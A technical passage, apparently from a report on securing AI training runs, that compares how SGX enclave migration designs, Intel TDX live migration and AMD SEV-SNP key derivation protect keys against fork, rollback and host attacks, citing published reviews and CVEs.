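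Both attacks start the same way. The operator starts the enclave on server 1 and soon tells it to shut down. The enclave creates a counter, raises it to 1 and saves its state as version 1. The operator keeps a copy of that file and restarts the enclave from it.

To create a fork, the operator continues as follows:

1. It migrates the running enclave to server 2, where the enclave goes on working and saves versions 2, 3 and 4 with a counter on that machine.
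2. It kills the old process on server 1 and restarts it from the version 1 file.
3. The counter on server 1 still stands at 1, so the enclave accepts the file, and two copies now run with the same keys.

To cause a rollback, the operator lets the enclave work on server 1 for longer:

1. The enclave saves versions 2, 3 and 4 on server 1.
2. The operator migrates it to server 2, where it has no counter yet, and tells it to shut down.
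3. The enclave creates a counter on server 2, raises it to 1 and saves its state.
4. The operator restarts it with the old version 1 file from server 1. The version and the counter are both 1, so the enclave accepts a state from long before the move.

The rollback works only if server 2 can open a file from server 1. Native SGX sealing would prevent that, but a portable encryption key or one from a cloud key service would allow it. Making sealed data portable without moving the counters can therefore leave an enclave less secure than before.

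Gu and colleagues' method stops the source enclave after a move, but Alder and colleagues doubt that this prevents the fork. They say the method sets a flag that traps the old enclave's threads in a loop. A restart clears the flag if it exists only in memory. But if the enclave stores the flag permanently, it can never return to server 1, because a legitimate return looks the same as a fork. That would be awkward for a cloud operator, since a job may well return to a machine it has used before.

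### A portable key and a counter offset

Alder and colleagues set four requirements for a better method:

1. The enclave keeps all the guarantees that SGX would give it if it could not migrate.
2. It moves only with the machine owner's authorisation, and only to the correct destination.
3. Migration makes no fork possible that was not possible before.
4. Migration makes no rollback possible that was not possible before.

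The last two are relative to the same enclave without migration, so an enclave that never checks its counters remains as vulnerable as before. The authorisation rule protects the cloud provider more than a customer who distrusts the provider. The provider gives its machines the certificates that mark them as valid destinations during an initial setup that the design assumes is secure. Attestation still ensures that the data goes only to genuine SGX hardware running the right enclave, but the customer has no control over which genuine machine receives it unless the developer adds a rule to the enclave.

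The design puts a Migration Library inside each application enclave, where it replaces Intel's functions for sealing and counters. A separate Migration Enclave on each machine handles the transfer.

For sealing, the library generates a random 128-bit migration sealing key once in the enclave's life. The enclave encrypts its files under this key, and the library seals only the key to the local processor. After a move, the library on the new machine receives the key and seals it to that processor. As with a wrapping key for checkpoints, the files don't need to be re-encrypted. Developers can still use Intel's own sealing for data they want to keep on one machine.

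For counters, the obvious method would be to create a new counter on the destination and raise it one step at a time until it reaches the old value. That could take a long time, because SGX limits how often an enclave can change a counter. The library stores an offset instead and computes

effective value = offset + local counter

When the enclave moves, the old effective value becomes the new offset, and the local counter starts again from zero. Suppose the run from the earlier example saves every 1,000 steps, and the job raises its counter once per save:

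| Moment | Offset | Local counter | Effective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1, start of the run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server 1, after step 40,000 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Server 2, on arrival | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Server 2, after step 52,000 | 40 | 12 | 52 |

If the operator now gives the enclave on server 2 the checkpoint from step 40,000, the enclave rejects it because the checkpoint's version is 40 and the effective value is 52.

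The offset is stored in a sealed file, though, and the host chooses which copy of the file the library gets. The operator could keep the library's file from server 1, with its offset of 0, and restart the enclave there after the move. If the old counter still existed, it and the effective value would both be 40, and the old checkpoint would pass. The library therefore has to destroy the counters on server 1 before any data leaves. Any old copy of the file then refers to counters that no longer exist, and the library returns an error whatever the offset. Each SGX counter has a random component in its identifier, so the operator cannot recreate a deleted one with a lower value.

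The library also marks its own file as "frozen" after a move. That mark alone would not be enough, because the operator could supply an earlier, unmarked copy. Destroying the counters also avoids the problem with Gu and colleagues' permanent flag, since an enclave that returns to server 1 creates new counters.

The whole procedure runs in this order:

1. The application tells the library to move and gives the destination's address.
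2. The library blocks further work in the enclave, records the effective counter values, and orders the destruction of every local counter. It waits until the platform reports success.
3. It attests the Migration Enclave on its own machine and sends it the migration sealing key and the counter values.
4. The two Migration Enclaves attest each other and check that both machines belong to the same provider.
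5. The source's Migration Enclave sends the data. The destination's Migration Enclave passes it only to a local enclave with the same MRENCLAVE measurement as the source, and can hold it until that enclave starts.
6. The new enclave stores the key and offsets and confirms receipt.
7. The source's Migration Enclave deletes its copy.

The library sends about 1.3 KB of data, consisting of a 16-byte key, up to 256 counter values and a list of which counters are in use. It destroys the counters before sending the data, since otherwise the operator could stop server 1 between the two steps and have a working enclave on both machines. This order prevents that, although a badly timed crash can leave neither machine with a working enclave.

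The performance overhead was small. Over 1,000 runs, a move added 0.47 seconds to the VM migration. Raising a counter took 12.3% longer on average than with Intel's own function, while reading one was not measurably slower. Sealing was slightly faster because the library already had its key in memory and did not have to get one from the processor. The two components added 1,157 lines of code to the TCB, not counting Intel's standard SGX libraries.

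The enclave must save whatever it needs before the move, because the library doesn't copy running memory. A training job does this anyway. But the destination must run the same build, so a job could not use this protocol to change its machine and software in one step, as segment C does.

### SGX counters on current servers

Alder and colleagues' library depends on Intel's hardware counters, which cloud servers lack. The SGX instructions never provided counters. An early Intel paper explains that they came from the Converged Security and Management Engine, a separate embedded processor with its own firmware. When a developer asked on Intel's forum how to prevent the replay of old sealed data, a respondent said that client machines ship with this engine and servers do not.

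Intel has since removed the platform services, which include the counters, from all Linux systems, starting with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit for Linux. The counter functions are still available on Windows 10, but that is little use to a training cluster.

According to Intel, some cloud providers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip, in place of the old counters. The enclave reaches this chip through the untrusted host, so it needs a way to tell genuine replies from forged ones. Alder and colleagues' method also needs a deletion that the host cannot undo. The offset formula would work with any counter that meets both conditions, so the design can still be reused, although the 2018 software would not run unchanged.

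### Leaving the key with something that outlives the machine

Not every later design addressed the counter problem. MigSGX moves enclaves along with containers, the packages in which many cloud applications run, and speeds up the transfer by overlapping the saving and restoring of memory. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) lists it as having no protection against cloning, replay or rollback. Other researchers focused on a different weakness of the 2017 and 2018 methods, which require both the source and destination to be running when the key is transferred.

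Nakatsuka and colleagues wanted to use CRIU, a Linux tool that saves a process completely before anyone starts to restore it. The source enclave may be gone by the time the destination exists, so the two cannot attest each other. They solved this with a migration key service, which could itself run in a TEE. The source enclave verifies the service through attestation and deposits the key that encrypts its saved memory. The destination enclave later proves its identity to the service through attestation and collects the key. The same procedure works if the enclave is restored on the original machine after a restart, for instance one to install new firmware.

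To guard against forks and rollbacks, the source must already be unable to resume when it releases its saved state, and the service gives each key to only one destination. The enclave's developer can add further rules, such as a maximum number of moves. In a test with a small database in a 64 MB enclave, throughput dropped from about 1,300 to 750 transactions per second and recovered after about 1.4 seconds. The researchers ran this test on an Azure VM and stored the saved images in memory, so the result is a poor guide to moving a large state over a network.

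*TEEnder* (Guerreiro, Moura and Silva, 2020) gave a similar role to hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and encrypt data with them. According to Nakatsuka and colleagues, a series of flaws in SGX attestation motivated this design. They also point out that it slows migration and requires a cloud to install extra equipment.

A key service is one more thing for the customer to trust. Andrade, Silva and Correia, in *I Can’t Escape Myself*, found a way for an enclave to rely on its own code instead:

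1. The cloud provider keeps one SGX machine permanently in place and runs an untrusted helper service on it.
2. The application sends the helper its enclave file, and the helper starts a second instance of the same enclave.
3. The two instances attest each other, and the application's enclave sends its encryption key to the second instance.
4. The second instance seals the key to its own processor and returns the sealed copy, which the application stores beside its data.
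5. After a crash, a replacement enclave on any machine sends the sealed copy to the helper, which starts another instance to open it.

Mutual attestation and obtaining the key each take less than four seconds of processor time. The original server is no longer needed after step 4, but the fixed machine must remain available because nothing else can open the sealed copies if its processor fails. An operator would therefore want at least two such machines for a sixty-day training run.

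*SRX*, by the same researchers, Andrade, Silva and Correia, removes the fixed machine. It is designed for people who back up a password manager or bitcoin wallet across a few computers. Each computer in a group derives its own key pair from its processor's secret. A shared group file contains a common key, encrypted separately for each member. Any member can decrypt its copy and use the common key to derive the keys to the application's data, without contacting another member. Starting the enclave takes less than 30 milliseconds longer than with plain SGX, and fetching a key takes less than one millisecond.

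To join the group, a new computer generates a key pair and obtains an attestation of the public key. An existing member then checks the attestation, asks the user for approval, and adds the new computer to the group file. The existing member must be online for this second step, but the new computer does not have to be. A group loses its data if it has only one computer and that computer is lost.

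SRX deliberately leaves out rollback protection so that users can restore an old backup after deleting something by mistake. Groups can also fork if two members change the group file at the same time. Allowing rollbacks and forks is reasonable for a password manager with one owner, but a training run whose operator is the suspected attacker needs to prevent both.

### Waiting for the new machine to confirm

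Alder and colleagues disable the source before the destination does anything. Two recent designs keep the source in reserve for longer, so a failed move doesn't end the job.

The first is TALOS, by Vasileaidis and colleagues. The source machine suspends the application and exports its state, which the target machine loads. Software on the target records the program's memory layout and the system calls it makes while reloading its state. The target sends a digest of these observations to the source, which compares it with the expected value. If they match, the source shuts down the original. Otherwise, it aborts the move and can resume the suspended original. The researchers report about 550 milliseconds for the whole process, but their averages for its three phases add up to about 807 milliseconds.

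This order protects the job from a target that never starts properly. But if the host drops the final message, the source cannot tell whether the target is running. If the source treated the silence as failure and resumed, it would create a fork. TALOS has a registry that allows only one running instance of each enclave, but each machine keeps its own registry, so it would not detect a second copy on another machine.

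Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) deal with this moment explicitly in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*. Their toolkit, Keyfort, is designed for cars and small devices that use RISC-V, an open processor design. Keyfort extends the security monitor, a small layer of trusted firmware that starts and stops enclaves. Unlike SGX application code, the monitor can prevent an enclave from running. It also keeps monotonic counters in software and relies on replay-protected storage to preserve them across a reboot.

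A migration goes as follows:

1. The destination's monitor creates the new enclave but does not let it run.
2. Both monitors register the move and start a timer.
3. The source enclave encrypts its state under a key for this attempt only and stops accepting input.
4. The source's monitor pauses the old enclave. The destination's monitor activates the new one, which restores the state but does not yet accept input.
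5. The new enclave sends a commit signal, and the destination's monitor tells the source's monitor to destroy the old enclave.
6. The source's monitor confirms the destruction. Only then does the new enclave begin work.

The key in step 3 is k = H(s, m_S, m_D), where H is a hash function, s is the session key between the two monitors, and m_S and m_D are the measurements of the two enclaves. A later attempt uses a different s, so its key is different. If the first attempt fails and the source keeps running, nobody can use the state from that attempt to roll the enclave back to its earlier state.

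If anything fails before the old enclave is destroyed, the timers run out, the source resumes, and the destination's monitor destroys the new enclave. If the old enclave has been destroyed but the confirmation gets lost, neither enclave runs, and the source's monitor raises an alarm for a person to investigate. Wilde and colleagues considered keeping the old enclave until the very end, which would allow automatic recovery, but decided against it because lost messages could then leave both enclaves active for a time.

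In tests on two small boards with a 311 Mbit/s connection, Keyfort took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to move up to 16 KB, with the service unavailable for less than 0.7 seconds, and 4.5 seconds to move 1 MB. This is far too slow for 980 GB of training state but fast enough for a few keys, which are all that a job with encrypted checkpoints has to hand over. Like the 2018 design, Keyfort accepts only the same build on the new machine. It has a separate protocol for updating the software in place, so a job that needs to move and update has to do one after the other.

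### When the source disappears

The move from segment A to segment B is orderly, and any of these designs could handle it on supported hardware. Spot VMs typically get about 30 seconds' notice, and the fastest handovers take less than one second. Most of the designs also need the replacement machine to be running already, which is harder to arrange. Alder and colleagues' Migration Enclave can hold the data until the application starts, but the enclave itself must already be running on the new machine. A customer who is still waiting for a new server when the old one shuts down has nowhere to send the keys.

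Server 2 then crashes without notice at step 52,700. The table shows what each design needs before server 3 can take over, and whether its designers favored safety (never two copies) or recovery (never zero copies) when they could not have both.

| Design | What server 3 needs | After the sudden loss of server 2 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | A live source | Cannot take over | Safety |
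| Alder and colleagues | A live source that has destroyed its counters | Cannot take over | Safety |
| Vasileaidis and colleagues | A live source | Cannot take over | Recovery, until the target proves itself |
| Wilde and colleagues | A source that confirms the old enclave's destruction | Cannot take over | Safety |
| Nakatsuka and colleagues | The key service and a finished export | Only if the export had finished | Safety |
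| Andrade and colleagues, fixed machine | The helper's machine | Takes over from a saved file | Recovery |
| Andrade and colleagues, SRX | Earlier admission to the group | Takes over from a saved file | Recovery |

The designs that need a live source fail here because server 3 cannot tell whether server 2 is dead or just disconnected, and better engineering would not change that. A protocol that waits for server 2 to destroy its counters or confirm a commit will wait forever if server 2 is dead, but one that stops waiting will create a fork if server 2 is still running.

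A source machine that fails partway through a planned move causes a similar problem. Alder and colleagues' Migration Enclave keeps the data if the network or the destination fails, and can try another destination later. But if the source loses power after destroying its counters and before sending anything, the transfer data in its memory is lost. The library's file on disk refers to counters that no longer exist, so rebooting the source does not restore a working enclave.

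Nakatsuka and colleagues' key service moves the risk to the destination server. After the service releases the key to server 3, a strict reading of the rule forbids a second release, so if server 3 crashes before saving any state of its own, server 4 gets nothing. The service also doesn't help with an unexpected crash, because the source is supposed to stop once it has exported its state. A job that exported regularly and continued training would break the rule that prevents forks.

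The two designs by Andrade and colleagues do allow recovery. With SRX, the customer could admit server 3 to the group while server 2 was still healthy, and server 3 could then open the latest checkpoint by itself. But it could also open the one from step 40,000, and it could not detect from the files and keys alone that a later checkpoint exists or that server 2 is still training. A job that needs both safety and recovery therefore requires a record outside the two machines, such as a counter service replicated across several others. Alder and colleagues note that an enclave using such a service would no longer have to move its counters, but would still have to move the keys that identify it to the service.

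## How does Intel TDX move a running confidential VM?

TDX supports live migration of a confidential VM and encrypts its memory and processor state in transit. The guest's keys are ordinary data in that memory, so they move with it without any action by the guest. In most of the enclave designs above, the application or a library inside it has to send its keys to a successor.

The host's hypervisor organises the move, even though TDX treats the host as hostile. The protocol therefore has to prevent the host from reading or altering the VM's memory in transit, and from ending up with two running copies of the VM.

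### The Migration TD

Intel's migration protocol (Intel, September 2025) relies on two pieces of trusted software on each server. The first, the TDX module, is Intel software that runs in a protected processor mode and manages all the confidential VMs on the machine. The hypervisor cannot read a VM's private memory, so it calls the module to export pages and receives only ciphertext. The second, the Migration TD, is a separate confidential VM (Intel calls these trust domains, or TDs) that approves or rejects each move and exchanges the keys for it. AMD gives a similar job to a migration agent.

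Any vendor may write a Migration TD, and one Migration TD can serve several VMs. It belongs to the TCB of every VM it serves, since anyone with the migration keys can decrypt the VM's memory in transit. The host therefore has to bind the Migration TD to the VM before the VM's measurement is final. Otherwise, the host could wait until the VM had passed attestation and received its secrets, then attach a Migration TD that leaks them.

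*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes pre-binding, in which the host declares only the hash of the Migration TD when it builds the VM. The Migration TD itself does not need to start until a move is due.

### From the first handshake to the start token

Suppose that a small VM coordinates the training run from the earlier example. It has 16 GB of memory, holds the run signing key, and runs on server 4, which the operator wants to patch. Server 5 is ready to take over. The host created the VM as migratable and bound a Migration TD to it, so the move can proceed as follows:

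1. The host on server 5 creates an empty VM to receive the state, and the TDX module there gives it a new memory-encryption key. The host binds a Migration TD to this VM too.
2. The two Migration TDs attest each other and set up an encrypted channel.
3. They check both servers against a migration policy. The policy can require minimum security versions, particular platform features and an acceptable Migration TD at the other end.
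4. Each server's TDX module generates a migration session key, a 256-bit key for AES-GCM. The local Migration TD reads this key and sends it to the other Migration TD, which installs it as the decryption key on its side. The session thus has one key for each direction.
5. The source exports the settings that have not changed since the VM's measurement became final. They go first because some of them control how the memory moves.
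6. The host copies the memory while the coordinator keeps running. If the coordinator changes a page after its export, the host has to export that page again. Intel calls this the in-order phase.
7. The host pauses the coordinator, which starts the blackout, a period in which the VM runs on neither server. The source exports the processor registers and other remaining state, along with the new contents of any page that has changed since its last export.
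8. The source's module issues a start token, which the session key authenticates. The token shows that the VM will no longer run on server 4.
9. The host on server 5 gives the token to its module and commits the import. The coordinator continues from the point where it stopped.

The host can send the remaining pages after the start token, in any order, because the memory on server 4 no longer changes. With an option called post-copy, the coordinator resumes before all its pages have arrived, and the host fetches a missing page when the coordinator tries to use it. Post-copy shortens the blackout, but the coordinator then depends on both servers until the last page arrives.

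The length of the blackout depends largely on how quickly the VM changes its memory. Let M be the size of the memory, B the speed of the link, and d the rate at which the VM changes pages that the host has already copied. Each round of copying takes as long as the data from the previous round requires, so after n rounds

data still to copy = M × (d/B)^n

If the link carries 2 GB per second and the coordinator changes 0.2 GB of memory per second, the first round takes 8 seconds and leaves 1.6 GB. After three rounds, 16 MB remain, which take 8 milliseconds to send during the blackout, plus some time for the processor state. Remote connections should survive such a move because the pause is much shorter than their timeout. But if a VM changes its memory as fast as the link can carry it, the remainder never shrinks, and the move requires either a long blackout or post-copy.

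A hostile host might try to deliver an old copy of a page after a newer one. The modules enforce the order within each stream of exported data, but the host may use several streams at once for speed. The protocol therefore divides the session into epochs and allows each page to move only once per epoch. According to Intel's June 2026 interface specification, the token that marks a new epoch includes the total number of bundles that the source has exported so far, so the destination can tell if any are missing.

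Under the same specification, each nonce contains the stream number and a counter that only increases, and every session uses new keys, so the modules avoid repeating a nonce. The modules also authenticate each page's address and access permissions, so the host cannot put a page in a different place in the VM's memory.

The policy check gives less control over the destination. Intel's examples of policy requirements cover versions and features, not the server's location or owner. An operator could move a VM to a genuine, fully patched server in a room equipped for physical attacks. Since December 2025, Intel's documentation page has listed a possible remedy, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a remote party establish who physically controls a server.

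### What prevents a second copy

Server 4's module issues the start token only when the VM has stopped there for good, and the coordinator can run on server 5 only after that server's module has received the token. If the move fails, the rules for aborting it depend on whether the token already exists.

Before the start token, the host on server 4 can abort the move by itself, and the coordinator resumes there. After the start token, only server 5 can abort the move. Its module issues an abort token, which shows that the VM will not run on server 5. Server 4 needs this token before it may run the VM again. Server 5 cannot issue an abort token once it has committed the import.

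| Failure | Server 4 | Server 5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start token | Can resume the VM | Cannot run it | The VM stays on server 4 |
| After the start token, before the commitment | Needs an abort token | Can commit or abort | The VM continues on one of them |
| Server 5 crashes between the two | Needs a token that nobody can issue | Has lost the state | No running copy |
| After the commitment, with all pages copied | Cannot run the VM | Runs it | The VM stays on server 5 |
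| Server 4 crashes during post-copy | Has lost the remaining pages | Lacks part of the memory | No usable copy |

The third row follows from the token rules. Like the enclave designs of Alder and colleagues and of Wilde and colleagues, TDX is designed to lose the VM rather than risk two copies of it. A coordinator that holds the only copy of a signing key could therefore lose the key if a crash happens at the wrong moment, even during planned maintenance.

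The host can record the encrypted transfer, but it cannot import the recording again, because the next empty VM will have different session keys. This protection depends on an honest Migration TD, since one that gave two destinations the same key would let both import the VM. It also covers only copies made by migration. The host can still boot a second coordinator from the original disk image, and a key service that checks only the measurement would give the second coordinator the same keys as the first.

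Both servers have to be running during the move. Even in what Intel calls cold migration, where the VM is suspended throughout, the source has to transfer it directly to the destination. The September 2025 specification excludes snapshots, where an encrypted image of a VM is stored on disk until a server loads it. Intel suggests that the guest could save and restore itself instead, which is what a training job does when it writes a checkpoint.

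The June 2026 interface specification also mentions S4 (hibernation to disk) as a separate feature that reuses the export and import functions. Even where a module supports S4, a host might try to restore an old saved image, so hibernation needs its own protection against rollback.

### What happens to the keys

The move doesn't change the coordinator's run signing key or any checkpoint keys in its memory. They cross the network encrypted under the session key, and the module on server 5 re-encrypts them under the new VM's memory key.

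After the move, server 5 signs the coordinator's attestations with its own hardware attestation key and reports its own firmware versions. If an earlier attestation from server 4 contains a hash of the run's public key, it is still evidence that the coordinator committed to that key on server 4, but not of where the key is now. To establish that, a verifier needs a fresh attestation from server 5.

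The coordinator might not know that it should request a new attestation. Intel says the VM plays a passive role and is not directly aware of the migration. The operator could notify the guest, but a verifier that distrusts the operator should request a new attestation at regular intervals instead of waiting to be told about a migration.

This smooth transfer does not extend to sealing, which TDX 1.5 lacks and Cocoon expects only in TDX 2.0. *Loose SEAL*, an undated proposal on the forum of the blockchain research company Flashbots, suggests that the risk of replay attacks on sealed data may explain its absence.

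Developers who use TDX 2.0 should check that their exact module version has a sealing function before relying on one, and should not expect the sealing key to migrate with the VM. Intel's list of what migrates includes memory, processor state and the VM's settings, but no secret from the old processor. If a future sealing key depends on such a secret, as it does in SGX, the VM would derive a different key on server 5 unless Intel adds a way to transfer the old key.

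With the current workarounds, a live migration could leave a guest unable to open its encrypted disk after its next restart. The SGX enclave that Cocoon uses, like the similar helper that *Loose SEAL* proposes, derives keys that are tied to one server. After the migration, the guest can still read its disk because the derived key is in its memory. When it restarts, perhaps weeks later, it has to request its key from the enclave on the new server, which derives a different key, and the disk won't open. A guest that may migrate should store a second copy of its disk key, encrypted under a key that does not depend on the server.

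### What an attestation shows about migration

A verifier can see whether a host is able to move a VM, but has much less evidence of whether it has done so.

| Question | Evidence in the attestation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the host migrate this VM? | The MIGRATABLE bit | Whether a migration has happened |
| Which Migration TD is bound to it? | SERVTD_HASH, a hash of the VM's binding table | Whether that program is secure |
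| On what kind of platform did the VM start? | Initial processor and module versions and platform model, in the June 2026 specification | Which individual machine it was |
| How many times has it moved? | None | The number, dates and destinations of the moves |

When the host binds a Migration TD, it can set flags that leave individual fields out of the Migration TD's hash. One of these fields is the measurement of the Migration TD's code, and without it the hash does not identify the program. The flags are part of the binding table, so a verifier that expects one exact value of SERVTD_HASH will detect any change to them. A verifier that looks only at the Migration TD's hash has to check the flags separately.

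The June 2026 specification describes a longer record that contains the hashes of both the initial and the current Migration TD. The two can differ because the specification also defines a way to rebind a VM to a different Migration TD.

If the initial versions in this record differ from the current ones, either the VM has moved or the operator has updated the server's software, which TDX allows while VMs exist. But if the VM moves between two servers of the same model with the same versions, the record does not change. Intel has reserved a field for the hash of an audit log that could one day contain a history of moves, but the specification sets the field to zero.

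A verifier that has kept an earlier attestation can also compare the platform key that signed it with the key that signed the current one. A different key indicates a different platform, but the comparison does not show whether the VM ran on other platforms in between. The initial versions remain useful even when a verifier knows about the move. If the coordinator generated its signing key on a server with a known flaw, moving to a patched server does not make the key safe, and the current versions alone would not show the problem.

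### Intel's plan to replace the Migration TD

A customer who allows migration has to find out who wrote the Migration TD, obtain its expected hash and decide whether to trust it. In a November 2025 draft, Intel (2025) proposes replacing the Migration TD with an extension of the TDX module, which would attest the other server, check the policy and exchange the session keys. The memory transfer would not change.

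The migration policy would become a document, and the host would store its SHA-384 hash in the VM's settings before the measurement is final. The VM's attestation would include this hash. At the start of a move, the host gives the policy to the source's module, which hashes it and stops if the result differs from the stored hash. The host then passes messages between the modules on the two servers by calling one function, TDH.MIG.SETUP, repeatedly until it returns success or an error.

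A verifier could then read the policy and compare its hash, which is simpler than judging a Migration TD's code. The extension would still be in the TCB of every migratable VM, but it would come from Intel and share the module's security version number. According to Intel, a flaw in the extension could not compromise the module, because the module does not trust its extensions.

The drawback is that the policy would stay fixed for the VM's whole life. If researchers found a serious flaw on day 20 of a sixty-day run, the customer would have to create a new VM to tighten the policy and rule out destinations without the patch. The June 2026 specification also lets each platform have its own policy, but the host supplies that policy, so it does not help a customer who distrusts the host.

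The replacement has moved from a draft into the main specifications, but it is not yet a product. Intel (2026) describes the general framework for module extensions in its May 2026 base specification. The June interface specification includes TDH.MIG.SETUP as an unreleased feature that is subject to change. Intel's documentation page, which has entries as recent as September 2026, still lists the November draft as open for community review. A customer planning a run in late 2026 should therefore expect to deal with a Migration TD.

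### Two reviews found serious flaws

Migration adds a lot of code to the TCB. Version 1.5 of the TDX module has 34,862 more lines than version 1.0, which support live migration and other new features, such as running VMs inside a confidential VM (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*).

Microsoft and Intel reviewed TDX 1.5 over four months and published their results in August 2024. In that review, Hania and colleagues examined 29 attack vectors, confirmed 6 vulnerabilities, 4 of them in live migration, and made 15 further recommendations. The CVE numbers in the table are public identifiers for the flaws.

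| Flaw | CVE | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| A host could forge a VM's attestation through migration | CVE-2023-47855 | TDX module 1.5.05 |
| A host could bind a malicious Migration TD after attestation | CVE-2023-47855 | TDX module 1.5.05 |
| The attestation hash could be inconsistent after rebinding | CVE-2023-47855 | TDX module 1.5.05 |
| The module did not check imported state properly | CVE-2023-45745 | TDX module 1.5.01.02 |
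| The module mishandled processor-trace registers when switching VMs | CVE-2024-39283 | TDX module 1.5.01 |
| Calls to the TDX module could disrupt ordinary hypervisors | CVE-2024-22374 | Platform update |

The forgery was possible because the trust was circular. A verifier trusts the Migration TD because the VM's attestation identifies it, but during a move, only the Migration TD's keys protected the data from which the destination builds later attestations. A host that controlled a malicious Migration TD could alter that data to make its own VM appear to be somebody else's. It could also mark the altered VM as non-migratable, so the flaw put customers at risk even if they had never allowed migration.

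After Intel's fix, a migrated VM's attestation always identifies the Migration TD that the host bound to the empty VM at the destination, and an attacker can no longer replace that identity in transit. If the attacker binds an honest Migration TD at the destination, that TD will not work with a malicious one at the source. The module also no longer imports a VM that is not marked as migratable. To address the second flaw, Intel disabled the feature that had allowed rebinding.

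Google and Intel reviewed the TDX module in the second and third quarters of 2025. Unlike Google's earlier review, this one included tests on a machine that could run TDX. Swidowski and colleagues found five vulnerabilities. The most serious, CVE-2025-30513, let a malicious host make a VM debuggable during migration and then inspect its memory. The host could start the migration after the VM had passed attestation, when its keys were already in memory. The other four could leak the TDX module's own confidential memory.

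Intel has fixed all five flaws, starting with module version 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the platform. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against its customers. Because of how the 2024 forgery worked, a verifier should reject attestations from older modules even if the VM has migration turned off.

A given Migration TD may still be insecure after the fixes, and neither review examined this component. Google's team left it out because it was not considered ready, and the Microsoft review covered only the TDX module and the two programs that load it. A customer who allows migration relies on the Migration TD to handle the keys to the VM's entire memory.

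### Which parts of a training system it suits

Live migration suits the parts of a training system that run on CPUs, hold little data and are awkward to restart, such as a key service or a coordinator that tracks the training step and signs records. Either could move off a server that needs patching without exporting its keys or dropping its connections. The customer needs a provider that offers TDX migration, and Google's launch in April 2026 covered only AMD machines.

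Live migration does not suit the GPU workers. NVIDIA's confidential mode does not support it, and Intel's protocol would not transfer GPU memory. TDX Connect, the part of TDX 2.0 that brings devices under the VM's protection, requires the host to detach them before the blackout. All the VM's private memory must then move before the VM can start, which rules out post-copy. The job would first have to copy its weights and optimizer state from the GPU into the VM's memory. At that point it may as well write an encrypted checkpoint, which would also survive a crash.

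Nor would migration have helped segment C, which followed a crash and needed patched software.

Migration and checkpoints can work together. The coordinator on server 4 could hold the run signing key while the GPU workers on servers 1, 2 and 3 stop and restart from encrypted checkpoints. The workers would send their checkpoint manifests to the coordinator to sign, so the key would never have to move between GPU servers. But if server 4 lost power without warning, the key would be lost unless the coordinator had already stored a protected copy somewhere else.

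## How do AMD SEV-SNP and virtual TPMs carry keys to a new host?

An SEV-SNP guest can request a sealing key from the processor's firmware, which a TDX 1.5 guest cannot do. If the coordinator on server 4 were an SEV-SNP guest, it could encrypt a copy of its run signing key with that sealing key and store the copy for use after a crash. Another server can decrypt the copy only if it can derive the same sealing key, which depends on the root key the guest chose. AMD offers three root keys, one belonging to the chip, one to the cloud provider and one to the VM.

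AMD has also specified how to move a whole SEV-SNP guest with its keys, but others have to write the software that performs the most sensitive step. A virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a program that imitates a TPM chip, can hold the signing key where even the guest's operating system cannot read it, but the virtual TPM's saved state also needs a sealing key.

### How a guest derives a key

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), revision 1.57, describes the procedure. The guest sends a request to the security processor over an encrypted channel, names a root key and selects the other inputs. The firmware returns a 256-bit key. Schematically,

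derived key = KDF( root key, privilege level, host data, owner's key, selection, selected fields )

The root key is one of the following:

- the VCEK, the chip's own attestation key
- the VLEK, the cloud provider's alternative to the VCEK
- the VM root key (VMRK), which belongs to one VM and moves with it

The firmware always includes the next four inputs when it derives the key. SEV-SNP divides a guest into four privilege levels, with level 0 the most powerful, and the key depends on which level the guest names. The host data is a 32-byte value that the hypervisor supplies at launch. The owner's key is the public key that verifies the signature on an optional "identity block", in which the guest's owner states the expected measurement. The selection records which optional fields the guest picked. The optional fields include the measurement, the firmware version, and the guest's own security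 version number.

If a guest selects the measurement, only the same build can derive the key again, much like SGX sealing to MRENCLAVE, so segment C, which runs patched software, could not derive it. The owner can instead tie the key to the identity block and the guest's security version number. A newer guest may request a key for its own version number or any lower one, so patched software can still open what the old version sealed. Similarly, a guest can request a key for any firmware version up to the one the platform has committed to.

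An owner who skips the identity block should always include the measurement in the key derivation. Without either, a hostile host knows or controls every input except the root key, so it could start its own VM on the same chip, send the same request with a VCEK root and receive the coordinator's sealing key.

The measurement may also cover less than the owner expects. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, it typically covers only the virtual firmware that starts the VM. The host could then boot a different operating system under the same firmware and get the same key. Measured direct boot avoids this by adding more components to the measurement, including, according to Asad and colleagues, the kernel, the initial RAM disk and the kernel command line.

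Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, point out that, unlike an SGX enclave, an SEV-SNP guest cannot add random bytes to its key request, so it cannot get a fresh key each time to limit the use of any one key. The coordinator should therefore use the derived key only to wrap other keys, as in the checkpoint design described earlier.

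### Which derived keys another server can recreate

The table applies when the guest makes the same request each time and the host data and owner's key match. A provider that put a machine's name in the host data would accidentally break recovery on a new host.

| Root key | Where the guest can get the same key again | Main condition | If the first server dies suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCEK | The same chip | The provider lets guests use the VCEK | No other server can derive the key |
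| VLEK | In principle, any server with the same provider's VLEK seed | The provider has loaded the VLEK, and the firmware is new enough | A replacement can derive the key |
| VMRK, with a migration agent | The server that receives the VM | The agent transfers the VMRK | Recovery works only if an agent elsewhere has kept the VMRK |
| VMRK, without a migration agent | The server to which the guest moves itself | Both servers are running | The key is lost |

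AMD keeps separate seeds for each enrolled provider. Its key service computes the VLEK material from a seed and a firmware version, then encrypts the result so that only one chip can load it. The key itself doesn't depend on the chip, so two servers with the same seed and version should hold the same VLEK.

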